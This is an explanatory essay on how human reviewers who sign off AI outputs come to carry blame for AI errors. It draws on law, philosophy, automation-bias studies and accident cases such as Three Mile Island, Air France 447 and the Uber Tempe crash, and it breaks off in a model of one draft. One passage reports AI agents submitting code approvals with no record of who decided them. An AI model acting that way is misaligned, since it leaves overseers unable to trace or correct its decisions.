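# Liability absorption: how human reviewers of AI outputs come to carry the blame

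## Sign-off, blame and liability: the terms and the three claims

Liability absorption means that the consequences of an AI system's error fall on the person who reviewed its output, however good the review was. A reviewer here is anyone whose approval an organisation requires or records before an AI output, such as a diagnosis or a piece of code, takes effect. The sign-off is the recorded act of approval, which ties the reviewer's name to the output. Critics suspect that some reviewers are there mainly so that there is someone to blame. That is largely an empirical question, and the evidence is scattered across accident reports, court records, psychology experiments and company logs.

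### Two approvals, one record

Suppose a health insurer uses an AI system to draft decisions on whether to pay for treatment, and company policy requires a doctor to approve every refusal. At nine o'clock the system drafts a refusal for a back scan, on the grounds that the patient has not tried physiotherapy. The doctor reads the two-line summary, finds it plausible and clicks "approve" after ten seconds. At eleven a nearly identical draft comes up for a different patient. This time she reads the referral letter, looks for physiotherapy notes and checks the policy wording, then approves the refusal after twenty minutes.

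Both refusals turn out to be wrong. The nine o'clock patient's physiotherapy notes were on page four of the file. The eleven o'clock patient's notes were missing because the clinic had never sent them.

The insurer's database now holds two rows, each with a case number, the doctor's name, a time and the word "approved". The ten-second approval was a superficial sign-off: it involved no check capable of finding an error. The twenty-minute one was a real review that happened to face an error the file could not reveal. Nobody reading the two rows could tell which was which. (If the system also stored the moment she opened the file, that would be a hint, though a file can sit open on a screen while its reader fetches coffee.)

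Real records can be less clear. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of code approvals at a financial-technology startup, found that the records showed who approved a change, when, and which version, but gave only weak signs of how closely anyone had looked at it. For 71 of the changes that went into the main codebase, an AI agent had submitted the approval, and neither the account records nor the agents' transcripts showed who had decided to approve the change.

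Better logging helps with part of this. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify which document or which version of the rules her approval covered, and proposes a ledger that binds each approval to both. The ledger would establish what Alice approved, but not whether she read it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an over-reliant developer who approves a misleading security report, after which liability for a breach is hard to assign. It proposes permanently linking every AI classification to the person who authorised it, which would identify that person but not show whether they reviewed it carefully.

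### What can fall on a reviewer

Suppose the eleven o'clock patient comes to serious harm. Four things can happen to the doctor, and different people decide each of them. The family, her colleagues or the newspapers can blame her morally. Her employer can discipline her. The body that licenses doctors can restrict or remove her right to practise. And she can be taken to court, either in a civil claim, where the patient sues for money, or in a criminal prosecution.

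One incident can set off several of these. British doctors' defence organisations call this "multiple jeopardy", and the MDU's *What is 'multiple jeopardy'?* (2022) lists a patient complaint, a disciplinary inquiry, a complaint to the regulator, a negligence claim and a police investigation. The process is itself a burden. MDU Journal's *A long shadow* mentions a doctor who waited more than five years to be exonerated. Success in one forum doesn't settle the others. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates UK doctors, tells its case examiners that they may pursue a matter after a criminal acquittal, because the regulator has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities.

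In civil liability, the person at fault is not always the party that pays. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong, but a court must first find that the employee was negligent. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) build their argument on this rule in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. A patient who wants to sue the maker of an AI system has to identify and prove a defect in an opaque product, which is slow and expensive. A negligence claim against the doctor takes less evidence, and the hospital can afford to pay. So the doctor becomes a liability sink (by analogy with a heat sink), a person who ends up legally liable for an AI error because they are the easiest party to sue. Even when the hospital pays, it is the doctor who is found at fault. Lawton and colleagues reason from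 the law of England and Wales, and do not count how often such claims have succeeded.

### Control and knowledge

Whether the doctor *deserves* blame is a separate question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually accept two conditions for deserving blame, each necessary and together sufficient. The person must have had an adequate degree of control over the action, and must have been aware, in the right way, of what they were doing and its possible consequences.

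In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But if he made that mistake because he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or had ignored a warning sign above the button, his ignorance may be his own fault. Most philosophers think that culpable ignorance does not excuse, or at least not completely.

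The ten-second approval looks a lot like the unread booklet. The doctor never opened the file, so she did not know the refusal was wrong. At eleven o'clock she did not know either, but she had made a decent attempt to find out. She could still have telephoned the clinic, and people litigate how far a duty to check extends. On the usual view, she deserves more blame for the first case than for the second, although the harm may be the same. Consequences for her that ignore this difference are hard to reconcile with that view.

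Some philosophers, however, including Michael Zimmerman, hold that John is to blame for skipping the booklet only if he was aware at the time that skipping it was wrong. They apply the same condition to any earlier lapse that led him to skip it. If they are right, a reviewer who approves outputs without thinking because the whole office does may be much less blameworthy than she seems.

Control can fail too. If the insurer's targets leave ten seconds per case, she could hardly have read page four. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies both conditions to AI oversight. Overseers gain knowledge through monitoring, which requires that the relevant cues are available and that they notice and interpret them correctly. To have control, they also need the authority, the skill and a workable way to override the AI output, meaning to reject or change it. Gaube and colleagues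 warn of badly designed oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who is blamed for not catching a medical chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation.

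*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends a form of responsibility that doesn't require fault, called "strict moral answerability". But it applies this to the principal, the person who set the AI agent's rules and limits beforehand, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The insurer's doctor, who sees each draft at the end of the process, may never have had that opportunity.

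### Penalties for carelessness and penalties for harm

A conduct-based consequence depends on whether the reviewer took reasonable care, while an outcome-based consequence depends on whether harm followed, however carefully she worked. Tort law has both kinds. In negligence, a defendant is liable only for failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable for the harm regardless of care, as the manufacturer of a defective product often is.

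To decide what counts as reasonable care, American courts often use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, which Htin applies to AI in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. Skipping a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose, in the insurance case, that twenty minutes of the doctor's time costs $60, one drafted refusal in fifty is wrong, and a wrong refusal causes $10,000 of damage. The expected loss is $200, so skipping the check is negligent, assuming the check would catch the error. If the system improves until one refusal in a thousand is wrong, the expected loss drops to $10, and skipping the check is no longer negligent under the formula.

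English medical law has a different conduct test, the Bolam test. *Damned if they do, damned if they don't*, a briefing on AI in healthcare by the law firm Browne Jacobson, explains that the test is whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way.

In practice, a conduct test can become an outcome test. Htin argues that when an AI system is opaque, nobody can say clearly what precaution was reasonable, so courts are likely to reason in hindsight that because an accident happened, somebody must have skipped a precaution. It would take actual judgments to show that courts do reason this way.

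A careful reviewer's protection against this is a diligence defence, a rule or practice that removes or reduces the penalty for a reviewer who can show that they reviewed carefully. But careful review can be hard to prove. The doctor spent twenty minutes on the second patient, yet the database row is the same as for the first. Unless she kept notes, she has little evidence that she was careful.

### Why checking a mostly reliable system is hard

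A doctor's review can fail because of automation bias as well as a choice to look less hard. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it, and it affects experts as well as novices. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

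The effect is sometimes smaller. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people followed incorrect AI advice at rates of 9.0% in a sample of the general public and 3.9% in a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point. The study's design could not detect the other kind of error, in which people miss something the system did not flag.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why monitoring goes wrong, describes industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched it. Citing earlier vigilance studies, Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", which is also a fair description of a superficial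 sign-off. She saw a deeper problem in installing a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asking the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear on what basis the operator should reject the computer's decision. The operator's skill also decays from lack of use.

The half-hour limit does not transfer directly to a reviewer with a queue of drafts, who is not staring at a dial and can in principle stop and think about each one. The points about skill and about judging a system whose judgement is better than one's own transfer rather well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. It also reports that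 evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. In one randomised annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

Better AI may not make the reviewer's job easier. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) observes that as accuracy improves, the remaining errors become rarer, and that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. Higher volume can also outweigh a lower error rate. In the paper's example, AI tools triple the number of applications reaching a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by half.

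### The three claims

People who say that reviewers absorb the liability for AI errors are usually saying three things at once:

1. Consequences land on the named reviewer.
2. They do so whatever the quality of the review.
3. This makes approval pay better than scrutiny.

Liability absorption in the strict sense refers to the first two claims together. The third claim concerns an alleged effect on behaviour. Each claim needs different evidence, and any of them can be false while another is true.

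The claim that consequences fall on the reviewer is open to dispute, at least in law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a reviewer who handles three hundred proposals a day. It argues that her approvals do not transfer accountability to her, because under EU and Indian data-protection law accountability stays with the organisation responsible for the data. The book adds that no court has yet apportioned responsibility between the party an AI agent acts for and the person who reviews the agent. Even if the book is right about the law, the doctor can still lose her job or her reputation, so the claim may hold for only some of the four kinds of consequence.

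If she does face consequences, but only when she failed to check, then claim 1 is true and claim 2 is false. The ten-second approval becomes the risky one for her, so a regulator who works this way gives reviewers a reason to look harder.

Claim 3 does not follow from the first two either. Even if the doctor is penalised for every wrong refusal however careful she was, careful reading still catches some errors before they do harm, and she avoids the penalty for those. Approving is better for her only if the burden of checking outweighs the penalties it spares her, or if overriding the system carries its own risks. Medical Protection, a defence organisation for clinicians, thinks overriding does carry risks. Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* reports its view that clinicians who reject a sound AI output may face allegations of negligence if things go wrong, while those who follow a bad one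 risk becoming the liability sink.

Reviewers can also benefit from approving quickly where nobody blames them. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. A doctor with three hundred drafts to clear by five o'clock has a reason to approve each one in ten seconds, whether or not she could later be blamed. A log full of ten-second approvals is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that blame causes them.

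## The accident histories behind the moral crumple zone

Most of the evidence that people take the blame for machines comes from aircraft, a nuclear power station and cars, where the human was operating a machine rather than reviewing a document. Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone folds up in a collision to absorb the force and protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human bears the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish writes that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

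Elish takes the causes of the accidents from existing histories and official reports, and compares them with what journalists and commissions wrote about who was at fault. Her evidence therefore mostly concerns claim 1, that the person bears the consequences, and mostly one kind of consequence, public blame.

### Autopilots in court

In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) looked at American autopilot lawsuits from the 1950s onwards and found that autopilot makers mostly didn't take on more of the liability as their equipment did more of the flying. Courts applied their existing rules to the new equipment, and responsibility stayed with pilots and airlines.

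In *Nelson v. American Airlines*, a faulty autopilot threw an airliner into a sudden manoeuvre that injured a passenger. Mechanics had replaced one of the autopilot's components the day before. The passenger sued, and a jury found that the airline had taken due care. A California appeal court reversed the verdict because the airline had the burden of proving that the cause was unknown and unpreventable.

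More often the argument was over how a pilot had used the autopilot. In *Klein v. United States*, a small plane crashed while trying to land in the turbulence behind a jet. The claimants blamed air traffic control, but the court blamed the pilot for not using the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. Another court similarly faulted a pilot who flew into cloud by hand. These cases show that people can also be blamed for not relying on the machine.

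Manufacturers seldom lost these lawsuits. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta*, the claimants argued that the crew had accidentally switched off the autopilot because the switch had no guard. The court held that a warning in the equipment manual was, in effect, the guard. An aircraft manufacturer did lose in *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft*, where there was enough evidence to show that the autopilot had malfunctioned at the moment of disengagement. Elish and Hwang point out that a crash usually destroys such evidence.

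One sentence of US federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, underlies many of these outcomes by making the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. Elish and Hwang read this as making the pilot responsible for using the autopilot, not using it, using it wrongly and acting on its false readings. They call such a person a "liability sponge". In 1969 a New Jersey motorist, Milton Packin, contested a speeding ticket on the grounds that the cruise control had been operating the car. The court likewise held him responsible, ruling that someone who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it.

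The cases are less one-sided than the paper's title. Elish and Hwang call the early ones mixed, and in several of those the defendant was an airline, so an organisation paid even where the pilot was at fault. They discuss only a handful of judgments, too few to estimate how often pilots lose.

### Three Mile Island

A reactor like the ones at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, has two loops of water. The primary loop runs through the core and carries its heat to the secondary loop, which makes the steam that drives a turbine. If the water stops circulating, the core overheats and melts.

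Early on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow in the secondary loop. The automation responded as designed, shutting down the reactor and the turbine and starting the auxiliary cooling system. A relief valve opened to let pressure out of the core, as it should have, but then jammed open, and cooling water began to drain away. Replacement water couldn't get through because somebody had left valves in the supply pipes closed after a routine test two days earlier.

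The control room operators had little usable information despite the many alarms. No indicator showed that the test valves were closed, and no gauge directly showed the cooling water level. The operators had to infer the level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the auxiliary pumps that the automation had started. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium in the core melted.

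Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she criticizes people for not looking further back. The clogged pipe had been causing problems for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to deal with it. They had also told workers to test valves and document the tests in ways that saved time and money.

Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story on the regulator's report opened by saying that the operators had turned a minor accident into a major one. It mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it especially hard to control. The presidential commission, chaired by John Kemeny, described systemic problems and recommended much more attention to how people and control systems interact. Yet the early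 pages of its report stated that the equipment was good enough that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Twenty years later, a local journalist, Mike Gray, said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

Gray may well have been right about the pumps, but the operators would probably have left them alone if they had had a working water gauge. Elish documents the public blame but does not follow the operators into disciplinary hearings or court, so the case provides no evidence on the other three kinds of consequence that a reviewer can face.

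### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 is a "fly-by-wire" aircraft, so the pilot's stick sends instructions to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. Most of the time the plane is in a mode called Normal Law, in which the computer overrides any command that would take the plane outside safe limits. If the computer loses data it needs, the plane reverts to Alternate Law and loses that protection.

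On 1 June 2009, flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected, the plane dropped into Alternate Law, and an alarm alerted the pilots to the change. The most senior of the three pilots was out of the cockpit. One of the two junior pilots, probably panicking, pulled back on his stick, which raised the nose.

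An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. At that point in the flight, the angle should have been about 3 degrees, and the aircraft would stall at 10. The angle reached 23 degrees while the pilot kept trying to climb, and later reached 41.

Two features of the cockpit made recovery harder. Neither stick gave any feedback about the other, so for a time one pilot pushed forward while his colleague pulled back, without either knowing. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped at the most extreme angles, where the computer treated its readings as invalid. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the voice calling "STALL" came back. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

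The pilots' error is not in doubt here either. More than a minute into the emergency the plane was still above 30,000 feet, and Elish writes that the crew should have had the knowledge and the time to recover. She adds what made it less surprising that they didn't. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots monitor more than they fly, so they had had little chance to build or keep the skill they suddenly needed. (This is Bainbridge's point about decaying skill, in a particularly awful form.)

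French investigators reported in 2012 that a combination of factors had caused the crash, including feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's responses, communication and training. American coverage concentrated on the crew. CNN's story led up to a "total loss of cognitive control", and only its second half included the fact that Airbus already knew the pitot tubes on this model could ice up. Airbus had begun replacing them but had not yet reached this aircraft. Elish contrasts this coverage with the 1986 publicity for an earlier Airbus, the A320, when an aviation expert promised a plane that would protect its passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

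Elish's account stops there, and a court has since blamed the airline and the manufacturer. In April 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. The court found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal and convicted both companies. Airways reports that the judges held them "solely and entirely responsible" and called the crash a "foretold catastrophe", because the companies could have dealt sooner with the icing and with inadequate pilot training. The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Both announced appeals (Newsday, 2026), and Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions and the investigating judges' 2019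 decision to dismiss the case.

The conviction of the two companies complicates the use of flight 447 as proof that the pilot always ends up with the blame. The judges went further than Elish, who argues that control was shared, and held the companies wholly responsible. But the pilots were dead and could not have been tried. The conviction came seventeen years after the crash and fourteen after the headlines, and a pilot who had survived would have been known all that time as the man who pulled back on the stick.

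### The certification argument

Newspapers like to have someone to blame, which might be enough to explain the headlines. Elish also gives a more specific explanation involving how regulators certify autopilots.

An autopilot cannot handle every condition, so regulators require that the pilot be able to disengage or overpower it, and that the aircraft remain recoverable if the pilot takes a moment to react. Elish and Hwang quote US guidance from 2011 that allows the pilot three seconds to react after recognising a malfunction when the plane is climbing, cruising or descending, and one second when it is manoeuvring or approaching to land. They knew of no study that supported either figure.

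Elish's argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. An autopilot meets its standard if the pilot gets the specified time to take over.
2. So an autopilot that disconnects and leaves the pilot that much time has worked correctly.
3. Regulators certify the autopilot as a piece of equipment. They issue no certificate for the combination of autopilot and pilot, although it is the combination that flies the plane.
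4. If the combination fails, then, the equipment has no failure on its record, and the only component left that can have malfunctioned is the pilot.

On flight 447 the autopilot did what its designers intended when it lost its airspeed data. It handed over to the pilots.

Unlike the headlines, this argument bears on claim 2, that the human faces consequences regardless of the quality of their work. None of the four steps depends on how well the pilot flew, so the failure would be attributed to a skilled and careful pilot as readily as to a careless one.

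The argument has weaknesses. The guidance with the three-second figure covers small planes (Part 23 aircraft under US rules), not the A330, so its figures illustrate the reasoning but were not the standard Airbus had to meet. More importantly, accident investigators don't have to think in certification categories. The French investigators listed the system's feedback among the causes, regardless of whether it was certified. The argument explains why a maker can truthfully state that its product worked, but it explains official accident reports less well.

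Even so, investigators have sometimes reasoned in a similar way. Elish and Hwang describe a 1934 accident in which both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after take-off. The official report listed pilot error as the probable cause because the pilot had not tried the right fuel tank. It also noted that the fuel gauge had not worked properly and that supervisors had put the aircraft into service without establishing how much fuel it used. *Unsafe at any AUC*, which repeats Elish's certification argument, finds the same pattern in explanations of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, where the plant's operators took much of the blame.

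### Therac-25, where the blame went elsewhere

Elish does not think moral crumple zones form around every automated system. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it hadn't. The technician would then give the dose again. There were six known accidents involving massive overdoses.

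A human had typed the wrong commands and repeated the dose, which sounds like ideal material for a "human error" story. Instead, patients and families sued the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* ran a headline about a "Computer Mistake". Elish draws three differences from the case:

- **Timing.** Moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.
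- **What the operator could tell.** The technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, except when patients reported pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. The pilots of flight 447 had enough information, in principle, to recover.
- **Whether the system worked as designed.** The Therac-25 did not. In Elish's other two cases the automation did broadly what its designers had intended, and the trouble lay in the design.

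With one counterexample and three differences, it is impossible to tell which of them mattered. The second difference is the most interesting because it suggests that the public was not wholly unreasonable. The technicians who knew nothing had what philosophers recognise as a complete excuse, blameless ignorance, and people did not blame them. The people who were blamed had some information, though it was poor or came amid confusion. Partial information may leave an operator most exposed to later blame.

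### What the cases leave out

Elish analyses two accidents at length, plus one counterexample and some early trouble with self-driving cars. She picked the two accidents, both famous, because they show the pattern. She doesn't count how often the operator took the blame across a list of accidents, and her press evidence is a few prominent stories, mostly American. This is enough to establish that the pattern exists, but not how common it is.

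Misattribution is also hard to measure when the operators made serious mistakes, because they deserved some of the blame. Elish claims they got more than their share, but she has no way of saying how much more. Later experiments on blame are better suited to that question, because researchers vary how much control a person had and hold the rest of the story fixed.

She also states that the article is about cultural perceptions of blame, not theories of legal liability. She hopes to have shown that these perceptions may enter formal processes through media accounts and accident reports. She suggests that this could hurt people directly, because someone who believes an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights.

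Other papers describe harms that the moral crumple zone, a concept about blame, leaves out. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on human-AI teams in the military, discusses moral injury in operators who carry the blame for civilian deaths, feel like cogs in a machine, and see society treat a failure of the whole system as one person's bad decision. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) covers harm that can occur without an accident. AI tools can erode a professional's skills and "epistemic authority", meaning their standing as someone whose judgement others have reason to trust. Clinicians, for instance, report "losing control to AI" in their own decisions.

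Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, connect this loss of standing to liability. A company that markets a system as autonomous implicitly promises that it needs little human oversight. In practice, its reliability often depends on annotators, moderators and junior operators whose corrections nobody sees. The system gets the credit for their expertise when it works, and they are exposed to the liability when it fails. Elish's concept covers only the liability. She mentions at the very end of her article that the value and potential of people working with machines are also at stake, but she doesn't develop the point. The lost credit could matter to a reviewer every day, since a doctor who catches fifty bad drafts a month may simply make the software look good.

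### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elish opened her article with a case that was still unresolved when she wrote it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency. Within days, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

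The fullest account of the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as other things, including a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement, so it never predicted where she was going. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their drivers had occasionally encountered such pedestrians.

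The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then wait one second before braking, in case the alarm was false and to give the driver time to take control. If braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software would not brake at maximum force just to soften it. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car, to avoid possible radar interference.

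That left Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and weak oversight by the state of Arizona. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The investigators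 called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning people's tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. The NTSB therefore named the driver first, but also treated her inattention as something her employer should have anticipated.

The NTSB does not assign legal fault, so prosecutors had to decide that question. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB's final report, the Yavapai County Attorney in Arizona concluded that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

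This is strong evidence for claim 1, at least in criminal law, because the individual was prosecuted and the company was not. It gives claim 2 very little support. The prosecution did not have to rely only on the fact that somebody had died, because the cabin camera and phone records showed that Vasquez had not been monitoring carefully. A driver who had watched the road and still reacted too late could have used footage from the same camera in her defence. The insurance doctor has no such record of her own work.

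Anyone in the safety driver's role may not have been able to do it well for long. According to MIT Technology Review, Elish says regulators should ask whether the role is a reasonable one to give a person. The NTSB, summarizing the research, says humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. That doesn't excuse watching television at the wheel, but it makes Uber's decision to remove the second person from the car look worse.

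### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2015 Elish and Hwang predicted that liability for driverless cars would shift to whoever was overseeing them, even while companies marketed the cars as driving themselves. A Miami jury has since reached a verdict that is a partial counterexample.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, engaged. He dropped his phone, and while he bent down to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which left two-thirds of the fault with the driver. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the award as $19.5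 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and on 9 July several outside parties filed briefs supporting it. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that the verdict would impose a duty on carmakers to adopt non-standard features. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorney general of Florida, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, so the verdict may still be overturned or changed.

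McGee and Vasquez were both supposed to be watching the road and were both attending to a phone. The maker shared the fault in one case and not the other surely in part because the types of proceeding differed. A civil jury can divide responsibility into percentages, so it can find the driver badly at fault and still order the company to pay large damages. Prosecutors have to decide about each possible defendant separately, and a case against a careless individual on video is far easier to prove than one against a corporation for neglecting risk assessment. An injured person also has every reason to sue a company that can pay. This is the opposite of the "liability sink" argument about doctors, in which the clinician is the easier target.

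Benavides therefore counts against the strongest form of claim 1, that the human takes all the blame. It is consistent with a weaker form, since the jury still put most of the fault on the person in the driver's seat.

### When the human has time to read

The pilots of flight 447 had a little over four minutes to respond, and an attentive driver in Tempe would have had two to four seconds. The insurance doctor has time to open the file and turn to page four. A drafted refusal also normally has no effect until she approves it, whereas a car keeps moving unless the safety driver intervenes. She has more control than the operators in Elish's cases did, so she deserves more of the blame if she approves a bad refusal without looking.

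She may be unable to exercise some of that control if she has three hundred drafts to clear in a day. When a clinic forgets to send its notes, the file misleads her much as the full tank misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

Complacency is probably more relevant than panic when applying the accident cases to the review of AI outputs. People who approve insurance refusals don't work with emergency alarms sounding. But Vasquez had driven the same route 73 times without a crash, and a doctor who has just approved several hundred good drafts in a row has similarly learned to expect no problems.

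The certification argument may carry over best. Suppose the insurer's contract with its software supplier describes the system's outputs as drafts and the doctor as the decision-maker. A wrong draft then doesn't count as a malfunction, because drafts are allowed to be wrong, and the only wrong decision is the doctor's. Elish recounts that in 2015 Tesla proposed a similar arrangement for cars, in which the driver would "sign off" on each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal.

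*Unsafe at any AUC* describes how organisations can arrive at this arrangement without writing it into a contract. Managers leave doctors, lawyers or officers to decide how a new tool should fit into high-risk work, and nobody analyses whether the tool suits that work. The professionals then have to "repair" the technology into their workflow, reconciling its built-in rules with their own judgement as they work. Because they have real discretion, they appear to be in control.

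Elish's comparison with the Therac-25 supports two opposing predictions about whether reviewers will be blamed. A wrongful refusal tends to come to light slowly, through complaints and appeals rather than a front-page disaster, which should give investigators time to trace the fault to the software. But the reviewing doctor, unlike the radiation technicians, could have checked. She may be more exposed to blame if the interface shows her the entire file, even though her job gives her no time to read it, than if it shows her only the two-line summary.

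## When blame for outcomes rewards approval: the incentive argument

Claim 3 concerns how people act when they expect to be blamed, whereas the accident histories mostly concern who takes the blame. The obvious objection to the claim is that a doctor who suffers for every wrong refusal has a reason to catch those mistakes.

### Why paying for harm should encourage care

The classic form of this objection comes from the economics of accident law. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules for drivers who may hit pedestrians. Both rules make drivers careful. Under negligence, however, a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents he still causes, so he drives too much. Under strict liability he pays for them, so he also considers whether a trip is worth the risk.

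*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the reasoning in a line of algebra. Let x be what a driver spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident causes. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. A driver who pays h for every accident has that same sum as his expected total cost, so he chooses that level of care without anyone having to find out how he drove.

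This last point makes the objection stronger for reviewers. Courts can't observe some kinds of care, such as how often a driver checks his rear-view mirror, so a negligence rule can't require them. Drivers will skimp on such care under that rule, but not if they have to pay for every accident. The insurer's database doesn't record how the doctor read the file, so on Shavell's argument an outcome-based penalty should work better on her than a conduct-based one, which is the opposite of claim 3.

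But the argument assumes that the person who pays bears the whole harm every time and controls how much of the risky activity goes on. Neither is true of the doctor. She may face no penalty for a wrong refusal if the patient doesn't appeal, and any penalty she does face has no particular relation to what the patient lost. The insurer decides how many drafts the system produces.

### A model of one draft

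Suppose the doctor has a single draft in front of her. She can approve it unread, scrutinise it and then approve or reject it, or reject it unread. Her choice depends on eight quantities, and all the values here are invented:

- p = 0.02 is the chance that the draft is wrong.
- d is the chance that scrutiny catches the error in a wrong draft.
- q = 0.1 is the chance that somebody traces a missed error to her.
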